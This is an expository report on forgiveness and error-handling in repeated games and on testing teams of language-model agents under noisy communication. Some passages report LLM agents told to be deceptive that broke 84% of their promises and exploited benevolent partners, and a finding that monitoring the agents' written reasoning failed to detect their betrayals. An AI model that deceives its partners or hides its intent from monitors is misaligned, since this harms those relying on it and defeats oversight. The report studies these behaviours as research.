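Contrite tit-for-tat tracks who is to blame by giving each player a good or bad standing. Defecting puts a player in bad standing, unless that player was in good standing and the partner was in bad standing. The rule is to defect only when one's own standing is good and the partner's is bad. A player who defects by mistake therefore accepts one retaliation without defecting in return.

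Win-stay lose-shift, which Boerlijst and colleagues call Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If both players use it, they each defect once after an error and then return to cooperation.

If Alice defects by mistake in round 2, play continues like this, with her move written first, C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
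|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if Bob forgives at once | CC | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |

One isolated error lowers the pair's total payoff by 2 points under contrite tit-for-tat, by 3 on average under generous tit-for-tat, and by 5 under win-stay lose-shift.

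Perception errors change the ranking. Suppose Alice and Bob both play contrite tit-for-tat, and Bob cooperates but Alice's records say he defected. Alice defects in response, believing she is justified. Bob knows he cooperated, so he sees her defection as unprovoked and retaliates, also believing he is justified. If players misread moves but never make execution errors, each always considers itself in good standing, so neither becomes contrite, and each responds only to the last move it saw its partner make. Contrite tit-for-tat then plays exactly like ordinary tit-for-tat.

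Win-stay lose-shift recovers from a misreading as quickly as from an execution error. If Alice wrongly thinks her last move differed from her partner's, she defects. Their moves then differ, so both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, describes the usual way to calculate long-run payoffs. One works out how likely each outcome of a round is to lead to each outcome of the next, then finds the mix of outcomes that stays constant. For pairs who use the same rule, this gives the following averages (for contrite tit-for-tat, the calculation also has to track standings):

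| Rule | 1% execution errors | 10% execution errors | 1% perception errors | 10% perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.74 | 2.98 | 2.84 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.81 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 2.60 |

Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. The runs began with constant defectors and included rare execution errors. Contrite tit-for-tat or a similar strategy prevailed in 79 of 100 runs when the temptation payoff was 5.5, and in 71 of 100 when it was 3.5. The simulations had no perception errors, so they favoured contrite tit-for-tat, which copes worst with such errors. The researchers also describe Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay lose-shift that withstands both kinds of error.

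Forgiving rules can also succeed when players take turns instead of moving at the same time. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared all strategies with one or two internal states in a noisy game of this kind. The simulated populations settled into three stable outcomes, two of them uncooperative. In the third, a forgiving strategy dominated an alliance of cooperators.

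### When only one player sees the error

Economists call monitoring public if all players see the same signal of what happened, even an inaccurate one, and private if each player has its own signal. When Bob's van breaks down, both he and Alice can see that her parcels didn't arrive, but when her tracking system fails, only she thinks anything went wrong.

Private errors are harder to handle because a punishment works best when both players expect it. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed that both will stay home the day after any missed delivery. If both see the missed delivery, each expects the other to stay home, so each does best by staying home too.

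Now suppose only Alice sees a missed delivery, and she is sure that Bob meant to cooperate and that his van was working. She concludes her records are wrong. Bob has noticed nothing and will deliver tomorrow. If she doesn't deliver too, he will think she has broken the agreement, so she is better off ignoring the signal. But if she always ignores it, Bob can skip deliveries without consequences, and she can no longer be sure he will cooperate. A workable rule has to leave some doubt about what each player will do.

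One solution is to make the partner's payoff independent of what it does. Boerlijst and colleagues prove that this game has such rules, which they call equalizers. In one example, Alice always cooperates after rounds in which Bob cooperated. She cooperates with probability 1/3 if he alone defected, and with probability 2/3 if both did. If there are no errors, Bob's average payoff is exactly 3 whatever he does. He therefore doesn't need to guess what Alice saw, but he also gains nothing by cooperating.

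Even an apology may fail when the players remember different histories. *Don't Look Back in Anger* points out that formal theories of cooperation usually assume a shared history. If each side believes the other started the conflict, each expects an apology and neither offers one.

### What the folk theorems promise

Much of the theory of repeated games rests on results called folk theorems. In their basic form, they state that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs as an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. In this game that payoff is 1. The players can therefore sustain permanent cooperation, which gives them 3 each. They can also sustain an unfair arrangement in which Alice defects in every second round while Bob always cooperates, which gives her an average of 4 and him 1.5.

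Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) extend this to noisy public signals, as long as the signals are informative enough about who did what. Their result doesn't carry over directly to private signals, for the same reason that stopped Alice from punishing Bob.

The theorems show what is possible but don't predict what players will do. Constant defection is also always an equilibrium, so players still have to coordinate on a better one. The theorems also require players to be patient enough, and a real partnership may not last long enough to meet that condition.

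### Slow to anger

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people respond when a partner seems to have defected. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Cooperating meant giving up 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, the computer flipped each move with probability 1/8. It told players when it had flipped their own move, but not when it had flipped their partner's.

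When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of moves. With larger benefits, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. The researchers also varied the error rate in sessions with the largest benefit:

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 flipped | 1 move in 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
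| Return to cooperation after having begun to punish | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were much more patient when they knew that errors happened, and many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. But they forgave somewhat less often when errors were more frequent, which the researchers found surprising.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many players followed each of 20 strategies. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, only 6% to 9% used tit-for-tat. Nobody seemed to use win-stay lose-shift, even in sessions where it was an equilibrium. About 60% used strategies that overlook a first defection, such as tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Another 14% to 23% always defected, although cooperative strategies earned more in those sessions.

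FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one successful replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues (2016). The study's main limitation is that all the errors were public. Both players always saw the same moves, so the results don't show how people behave when their records disagree. The games also lasted only about eight rounds on average, too few to distinguish a long punishment from a permanent one.

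### Deciding whether it was an error

An agent that knows the error rate can calculate how likely a defection is to have been a mistake. Suppose Bob intends to cooperate with probability p, and Alice observes the opposite of what he intended with probability e. She sees a defection either because he intended to cooperate and an error occurred, with probability ep, or because he intended to defect and none did, with probability (1 − e)(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was an error is

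ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

This is above one half when ep is larger than (1 − e)(1 − p), which simplifies to

p > 1 − e.

With p = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the probability is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68, so Alice should think the apparent defection was probably an error.

The rarer errors are, the more trust this rule requires. If e is only 0.01, a partner with p = 0.95 probably did mean to defect. A second defection also changes the picture. If Bob's intention stays the same from round to round, each observed defection multiplies the odds that he intends to cooperate by e/(1 − e). Starting from p = 0.95, the probability that he does becomes:

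| Error rate | After one defection | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.54 |

At an error rate of 10%, Alice should therefore overlook one defection but not two, much like the patient players in the laboratory.

Her choice should depend on both the probability of an error and how much harm each wrong choice would do her. If wrongly retaliating would do her three times as much harm as wrongly forgiving, she should forgive whenever the chance of an error is above one quarter.

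### Where forgiveness breaks down

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built agents around this calculation. The agents know how often errors flip moves and learn how likely the partner is to intend cooperation after each kind of round. They also value actions that help them learn about the partner. The researchers compared them with otherwise similar agents that treat every move as intended. Each pair played 5,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the researchers ran each condition 30 times.

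The new agents kept an advantage over the simpler ones when the partner used tit-for-tat. The advantage may be small, because the versions chosen for this test scored almost the same in a preliminary search with fewer runs.

When the new agents played with copies of themselves, they did better than the simpler agents at low noise, but their cooperation collapsed between error rates of 10% and 15%:

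| Error rate | Trust needed to forgive one defection (1 − e) | Trust the agents learned (p) | Chance that cooperative intent lasts five rounds (p⁵) | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 25% |

The agents planned five rounds ahead, so they needed to believe that their partner's goodwill would last that long. At 15% noise, it usually didn't. They could still distinguish five rounds of errors from five rounds of hostility at least 97% of the time, but the hostility had become real. An error occasionally led one agent to retaliate, its partner correctly read this as deliberate, and both lowered their trust, which made further retaliation more likely. The comparison covered only three noise levels, so the exact level at which cooperation breaks down is uncertain.

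Agents cooperated more when they updated their picture of the partner less often. At an error rate of 5%, both agents cooperated in 82% of rounds when they updated every 50 rounds, compared with 16% when they updated every five. With frequent updates, a few unlucky rounds could damage trust before better evidence arrived. These agents knew the exact error rate, but in practice a designer may have to estimate it.

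The advantage of inferring intentions largely disappeared in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so it matters less whether a bad move was deliberate.

The danger zone of 10% to 15% may be relevant to language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that models' moves departed from the simple rule that fitted them best at rates between 7% and 21% per round, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano near the top. Not every departure is an error, since a model may be following a more complicated rule, but the moves look equally noisy to a partner that expects a simple one.

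### Explaining a defection

Agents that can talk may tell a partner which move they meant to make. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this with Gemma-3-12B, a small open language model. In each game, two copies of the model played 30 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, while the software flipped 10% of their moves. Some copies had instructions to be benevolent, some to be deceptive, and others only to maximize their own payoff. In half the games, the copies could send each other one sentence per round.

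Messages helped the payoff-maximizing agents recover from mutual defection. After both players had defected, these agents returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. In one game without messages, two agents kept retaliating out of step until both gave up on cooperation. In a game with messages, an agent announced that it was defecting this round but hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both soon did.

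This works only if agents usually keep their promises. The payoff-maximizing agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate and the benevolent ones broke none, but the deceptive agents broke 84%. In the two-player game, partners could respond by refusing to cooperate, so the deception left both players worse off. When the researchers used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread, messages helped benevolent agents and drove out deceptive ones.

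A group can't always refuse to cooperate with one member. In another game, four agents shared a resource, and each could either harvest it or clean up the pollution that threatened it. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, it earned 3.76 per round if the agents couldn't send messages and 7.13 if they could, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent agents couldn't stop cleaning in response without also harming themselves.

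In the same study, a classifier using the model's internal activity perfectly separated the deceptive agents' intentional betrayals from accidental ones, while one using their written reasoning did no better than chance. However, there were only 25 accidental cases, and an agent usually can't inspect the internal activity of a partner that belongs to another firm.

### Playing alongside a random player

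Some evidence suggests that language models become more forgiving in noisier company, but it is weak. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, entered models in tournaments against classic strategies. More successful players gained copies from one phase to the next. In one tournament, the researchers kept putting back a player that moved at random. They compared how often each model cooperated after its partner had exploited it:

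| Model | Ordinary tournament | Random player put back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the increase as adaptation to noise. But the models saw only the rules and the history of the current match, so they couldn't have known that the tournament as a whole was noisier. The increase may instead reflect a different mix of opponents. The ordinary tournament also had random players for most of its length. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and both models are now old.

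Forgiving a random player is also a mistake, because its next move doesn't depend on how anyone treats it. Against a player that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. An agent should save forgiveness for partners whose cooperation it can win back.

### How much to forgive

Forgiveness helps with a partner that makes mistakes, but it can also reward one that doesn't. Without errors, a partner that always defects produces these long-run averages:

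| Rule | The defector earns | The player using the rule earns |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 |

Generous tit-for-tat scores 0.33 less per round than ordinary tit-for-tat against a partner that always defects, but with 1% errors it scores about 0.72 more per round with a partner that uses the same rule. In a long game, it therefore does better on average unless more than about 69% of partners always defect.

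Win-stay lose-shift is easier to exploit. If errors flip 10% of moves, a player that always tries to defect against it averages 2.85 points per round, more than the 2.60 that two players using the rule would each earn. Mahadew and Shock's agents learned to exploit it at every error rate above zero. Tit-for-two-tats resists a constant defector, but not a partner that defects every second round. Without errors, that partner would average 4 points and tit-for-two-tats only 1.5. None of the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment seemed to alternate like this consistently, but a software agent could easily learn to by trial and error.

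Too much forgiveness can also undermine cooperation gradually. In Nowak's simulations, cooperative populations usually collapsed after their members had drifted towards being too forgiving, which let defectors spread. Large populations with a steady supply of new strategies resisted this better. However, errors were very rare in these simulations.

The best of these rules therefore depends on the kind of error. If both players can see what was done, contrite tit-for-tat is best, because it repairs mistakes without giving a constant defector anything extra. If their records may differ, generous tit-for-tat is safer. It is also reasonable when the designer doesn't know which kind of error to expect, as long as g, the probability of forgiving a defection, stays low enough that neither player gains by defecting.

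A designer can sometimes turn private errors into public ones. Alice and Bob could agree that a parcel counts as delivered when the customer signs for it, and both could read the signatures. If Alice's tracking system missed a delivery, the shared record would still show that Bob had made it. Neither firm should control that record, because a firm that did could hide its own defections.

Limiting how many excuses a partner can use also helps. If errors flip 10% of moves, a partner that always intends to cooperate will seem to defect about three times on average in a 30-round game, and seven or more times in only about 3% of such games. Alice can therefore accept the first few explanations without much investigation and stop forgiving at the seventh. Bob could still defect deliberately a few times without reaching that limit, but he couldn't do it regularly.

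## Testing language-model teams with unreliable messages

A designer can find out whether these remedies work by testing a team before relying on it. The main difficulty is that failures with different causes can look the same. Suppose two warehouse robots have to lift a crate together, and robot A gives the signal. The crate stays on the floor in each of these cases:

| A intended to | A sent | B received | A did | B did | Cause |
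|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | "Lift now" | Nothing | Lifted | Waited | Channel noise |
| Lift | "Lift now" | "Lift now" | Stalled | Lifted | Execution error |
| Wait | "Lift now" | "Lift now" | Waited | Lifted | Broken promise |
| Lift | "Lift on three" | "Lift on three" | Lifted on "three" | Lifted after "three" | Convention mismatch |

Sending the message twice would help in the first case but not in the other three.

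### A test procedure

Five steps help to separate the causes:

1. **Record four things for every agent and turn.** These are what the agent intended, what it sent, what its partners received and what it actually did. For a language model, the intended action is the one it chooses before the simulator changes anything.
2. **Run the team without added noise.** Also run it without messages, and give one model all the information to see whether it can do the task alone.
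3. **Add one source of noise at a time.** Each test should begin from the same starting situations as the noise-free run.
4. **Pair different models as well as copies.** Copies may share a convention that another model lacks, as Hayler and colleagues' programs often did.
5. **Run each test twice, telling the agents about the noise only once.** The rest of their instructions should stay the same.

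### Reversed choices in a stag hunt

Liu and colleagues followed the first step closely. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, in teams made up of copies of a single model. The agents took turns choosing stag or hare, and each saw the choices recorded so far.

Before each game, the simulator picked some agents at random. It then reversed every choice they made, changing both the recorded choice and the action taken. The same model then wrote a reason for each reversed choice. Nobody told the agents this could happen.

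In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the researchers calculated success twice, from the original choices and from the actions carried out:

| Agents reversed | Success by original choices | Success by actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (20%) | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 (80%) | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall from 97% to 12% follows from arithmetic. If all N agents choose stag and the simulator reverses F of them, N − F stag hunters remain. The hunt succeeds only if this is at least the threshold M, so the reversed share can be at most

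F/N ≤ 1 − M/N.

With five agents and a threshold of three, the limit is two reversed agents, or 40%. When the simulator reverses four agents, a group that agrees perfectly on stag always fails. The hunt can succeed only if at least two of those four choose hare, which the simulator turns into stag. The 12% success rate therefore came from groups whose cooperation had partly broken down, and it would have been closer to zero if the agents had been more willing to cooperate.

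The agents' own choices changed much less. Measured by their original choices, success fell by 19 percentage points, perhaps because agents saw more choices of hare on record. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when the record showed that everyone before it had chosen stag than when it showed that nobody had. This is only a correlation, since agents in the same game share a history.

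The record correctly showed the actions that counted, so an agent that trusted it was well informed. Liu and colleagues call this corrupted communication, but in this report's terms the reversals were execution errors that everyone could see, with invented reasons attached. When the simulator reversed four agents' actions, the remaining agent averaged only 1.44 per turn, less than the 2 it could have earned by always hunting hare. The instructions may have encouraged it to keep hunting stag, because they told agents to help the group reach the best outcome.

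The kind of error also affected early success. In a smaller test with three of the models, the simulator replaced the chosen agents' actions at random instead of reversing them. Success in the first round was 82%, compared with 61% for reversals, but the difference had disappeared by the third round. Arithmetic again explains much of the first-round difference. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator replaces three of those choices at random, at least one of the three stays stag 87.5% of the time, which is enough for the hunt to succeed, whereas reversing all three always makes it fail.

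The design has several gaps. There were no groups of five without reversals, so nobody knows how often these teams would have succeeded undisturbed. Success by original choices can't fill this gap, because those choices may already reflect earlier reversals. Nearly all the teams used one model, and the few mixed teams were too small a sample to show whether mixing matters. The simulator also changed the record and the action together. Separating their effects would take four versions of the test:

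| | Action carried out as chosen | Action carried out in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Record shows the original choice** | Control | Execution error that nobody sees |
| **Record shows the reverse** | Perception error | Liu and colleagues' test |

Comparing the two versions in the left column would isolate the effect of a false record. Liu and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

### An agent that never keeps its promise

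*Byzantine Cheap Talk* tested agents that mislead others deliberately, rather than through accidental reversals of their messages. It used a four-player stag hunt in which players earn 10 only if all four hunt stag, while a player who hunts hare earns 3. Before each choice, every player sent one word to the others. In some games, a simple program that always sent "stag" and always hunted hare replaced one player. The main experiment put four older models in each team (Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3), and later versions added GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

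The group could never succeed with the false promiser present, so its 0% success rate gives no information about the other players. Those players chose to hunt stag 98% of the time in the first of five rounds, 43% in the second and 38% in the last.

Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 per round, close to the 2.4 expected from earning nothing in one round and 3 in each of the other four. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually kept returning to stag and averaged 0.45. In one game, Qwen2.5 wrote that a player had repeatedly hunted hare, but treated the group's friendly words as a sign of growing trust.

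Giving up is sometimes a mistake, however. In another version, the program hunted stag half the time. The other three players averaged 2.37 per round, less than a hare is worth, but would have averaged 5 if they had always hunted stag. Hunting stag was the better choice for a player who thought each of its two honest partners was more than about 77% likely to join. If a test used only a program that always defected, the model that gave up soonest would look best.

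### Telling agents that messages are missing

The same researchers also hid some messages in games where no program replaced a player. In a "ring", each player saw only its two neighbours' words. In a "star", one player saw every word and the others saw only that player's. The researchers told some teams about these limits and not others. All four players hunted stag in these shares of rounds:

| Whose words each player saw | Told about the limits | Not told |
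|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Mostly one central player's (star) | 0% | 80% |

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* concludes that missing information does little harm by itself, and that cooperation collapses because agents that know some messages are hidden start to worry about what the unseen players intend.

The first row shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Nobody's words were hidden there, yet the two groups differed by 30 points, so something else in the instructions must have mattered. There were three other differences:

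- The instructions for teams that weren't told also left out the number of players, so that agents wouldn't notice a missing message.
- The instructions for teams that were told asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and added "Is it safe to cooperate?"
- In the ring and the star, players that weren't told also couldn't see what hidden players had done in earlier rounds.

The control games for the false promiser give an estimate of one of these effects. In those games, players saw every word and knew the group had four players, but the instructions didn't mention hidden messages. All four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The instructions for the 100% result differed only in leaving out the number of players, so leaving it out seems to add about 23 percentage points.

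The number of players can't explain the rest of the fall, from 70% to 5%, because both groups of teams knew it. The cause may be the knowledge that messages were hidden, as the researchers think, or the question about safety, which is more worrying when some players really are unseen. Agents that knew there were four players may also have been more troubled by a missing word. A cleaner test would leave out the number and the question for both groups, show them the same history, and give only one group a neutral sentence about visibility.

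The figures are also less certain than they look, because each comes from only 20 games of five rounds. Even with no failures in 20 independent games, the true share of games with a failure could be as high as 14%. These games were not fully independent, because the researchers used settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time. But two other sets of models also cooperated in at least 96% of rounds in the ring when they didn't know about it.

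Hiding the limits from agents would still be a risky remedy. It worked here because the unseen players were willing to cooperate. If one of them had not been, the others would have had good reason to be careful.

### What splitting a task costs

Teams can also do badly when no message is lost and nobody misleads anyone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this with 32 puzzles that one model can usually solve alone. They split the information for each puzzle between two copies of the same model, which could exchange up to 50 messages. The cost of splitting the task is

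cost = score of one model with all the information − score of the pair.

The tests covered 11 models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When working in pairs, the weakest lost about half their solo score, and stronger ones lost less. Scores fell most on mazes and other spatial puzzles, and least on puzzles such as seating plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone.

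Failed conversations tended to have one or more of four faults: an agent stated something that neither had seen, didn't ask for a missing fact, didn't combine the two sets of facts, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one maze, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the walls with rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some other coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned a route using the wrong wall positions.

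The researchers then added an instruction against each fault. All four together recovered 38% of the lost score. Leaving out one at a time gave these results:

| Instruction left out | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| State only facts that one of the agents has seen | 28% |
| Ask the partner for missing facts | 18% |
| Combine both sets of facts | 36% |
| Recheck the answer | 10% |

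Each figure has a margin of error of about 13 to 15 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but rechecking and asking seem to matter most.

Pairs of different models scored higher than the average of their separate scores. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.93 and 0.35 separately, and 0.71 or 0.76 together, depending on which went first. The researchers tested only three such pairs, all with GPT-4.1 nano as the weaker partner.

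A test designer who ignores the performance lost by splitting information between models will blame too much on noise. Suppose one model with all the information succeeds 95% of the time, a pair with a perfect channel 80%, and a pair with a noisy channel 65%. Noise accounts for only half of the 30-point shortfall. Some models also fail to share information even when they lose nothing by sharing it. In Yadav, Black and Sourbut's *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models reached about 80% of the best possible performance and others less than 20%, and more capable models weren't reliably more cooperative.

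A team without messages is a useful second control, because agents may coordinate without them. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of a model often beat the game-theoretic baseline in two-player games without communicating, though larger teams were much less reliable. Messages can even lower the score of a team that is willing to cooperate. In the shared-resource game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied, one benevolent agent and three payoff-maximizing ones earned a total of 9.4 per round without messages and 8.4 with them, because too many agents cleaned and too few harvested.

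The records of messages can narrow down the cause further. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three problems that all look like poor communication:

- **The message leaves out what matters.** One agent knew which connector a customer had ordered, and another knew which had arrived. With two equally likely types, each could say only that there was a 50% chance of a match, and exchanging those estimates told them nothing. In a set of 60 similar cases, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the product details gave 60.
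- **The agent doesn't send the message.** In another task, one agent had to look up a code that only its partner knew. A small Gemma model failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.
- **The receiver doesn't use the message correctly.** A Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries but found the right one in only 22 of 25 cases. When the researchers let it reason for longer, it got all 25 right.

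Giving the same model all the evidence directly helps to identify the third problem. If it still fails, better messages won't be enough.

### Newer models on a damaged network

Few tests combine the newest models with unreliable messages. Chirra and colleagues' programs coordinated very well, but the researchers added no noise to the games. *Worse Together* (2026) includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models in teams with a coordinator, teams of equals and silent teams.

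*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) is the best example of changing one thing at a time. Four simulated defenders had to keep intruders out of a region for 40 seconds. In one kind of team, a commander gave all the orders. In another, the defenders bid for tasks, and an auction program ensured that no two took the same one. In the third, each defender chose for itself. Most runs used a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

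The researchers ran every team from the same 30 sets of starting positions, with two and with four intruders. They first used a perfect network and then damaged it in four ways. Each figure below is the change in how often intruders got through, in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval:

| Damage | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of messages lost at random | At most 2 either way | At most 2 either way | At most 2 either way |
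| 30% lost in bursts | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| One defender sends false positions | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

Random and burst losses have the same average rate in this simulation, but bursts produce long gaps much more often. A link that loses messages at random loses five in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. With bursts, the probability is about 4.7%, nearly 20 times as high. A designer who tests only random losses may therefore miss the long gaps that do the most harm.

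Only one of the intervals in the table excludes zero. Each comparison used 60 runs per condition, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points when the failure rate is near 30%. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change would require about 330 runs per condition, or somewhat fewer if matched starting positions remove some of the variation.

Other records can show damage that does not appear in the final score. With a short radio range, two or more defenders in the auction team took the same task in 27% of checks, compared with none on a perfect network, but the number of intruders that got through did not increase. In the commander team, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived.

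Teams handled false reports much better when the commander used a stronger model. With GPT-6.1 Sol, intruders got through in 8 of 60 runs on the perfect network and 4 of 60 with false positions, compared with 15 and 22 for the cheap model. However, the simulation paused while the models generated their answers, which typically took 5.7 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.0 for the cheap model. A real team would lose some of this advantage because events would continue while it waited.

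Ullah and colleagues also tested the effect of a warning. They gave defenders pictures of everything in the air and disguised the intruders as birds. In an auction team using GPT-6.1 Sol, defenders ignored intruders in 59% of their answers. Adding one sentence saying that intruders might look like birds reduced this to 0%. As commander, the same model left intruders without a pursuer in 61% of its decisions before the warning and 25% after it. The cheap model still often made the mistake after the warning. The test used only five sets of starting positions, but the results suggest that a warning can help when it names the particular trick and the model is capable enough to use it. In the hidden-message test, by contrast, agents had a reason to worry but could act on it only by hunting hare.

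### How each source shows itself

Once the designer has run the controls, each source of noise leaves a different pattern:

| Source | Pattern in the results | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Channel noise | Messages received differ from those sent, for copies and mixed pairs alike | Send each message more than once |
| Convention mismatch | Messages arrive intact, but some pairs nearly always fail | Give both agents the same written convention |
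| Execution error | The intended actions would have succeeded more often than those carried out | Make the actions more reliable |
| Perception error | Partners' records of the same action disagree | Let both read one shared record |
| Partial observability | One model with all the facts succeeds, but the team never exchanges a fact it needs | Have agents report or ask for that fact |
| Different versions of the task | Each agent's choice is right by its own description | Give both the same description |

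Giving a model a written description of its partner's conventions can improve coordination and also test whether unfamiliar conventions caused the low scores. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by models with a Hanabi bot that follows a set of conventions used by human players. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 out of 25 with this bot. When the model was given a description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.3, close to the 21.1 the bot scores with a copy of itself. With bots trained on records of human games, which need not follow those conventions, the description lowered the score slightly, from 19.3 to 18.2. The improvement therefore came from matching the first bot's conventions, not from generally better play.

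Comparing copies with mixed pairs can also show how much each fault contributes. In the ferry game, the success rate s, the chance q of a shared convention and the chance e of a flipped signal satisfy 2s − 1 = (2q − 1)(1 − 2e). Suppose copies known to share a convention succeed 95% of the time. Then q = 1, so e = 0.05. If mixed pairs average 86% on the same channel, then 2q − 1 = 0.72/0.9 = 0.8, so q = 0.9.

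The designer can check this estimate against the scores of individual pairs. About nine in ten mixed pairs should succeed 95% of the time, and the rest 5%. If every mixed pair instead scores about 86%, clashing conventions aren't the cause, and the designer should look for something that affects every pair, such as a message format that one of the models often misreads.
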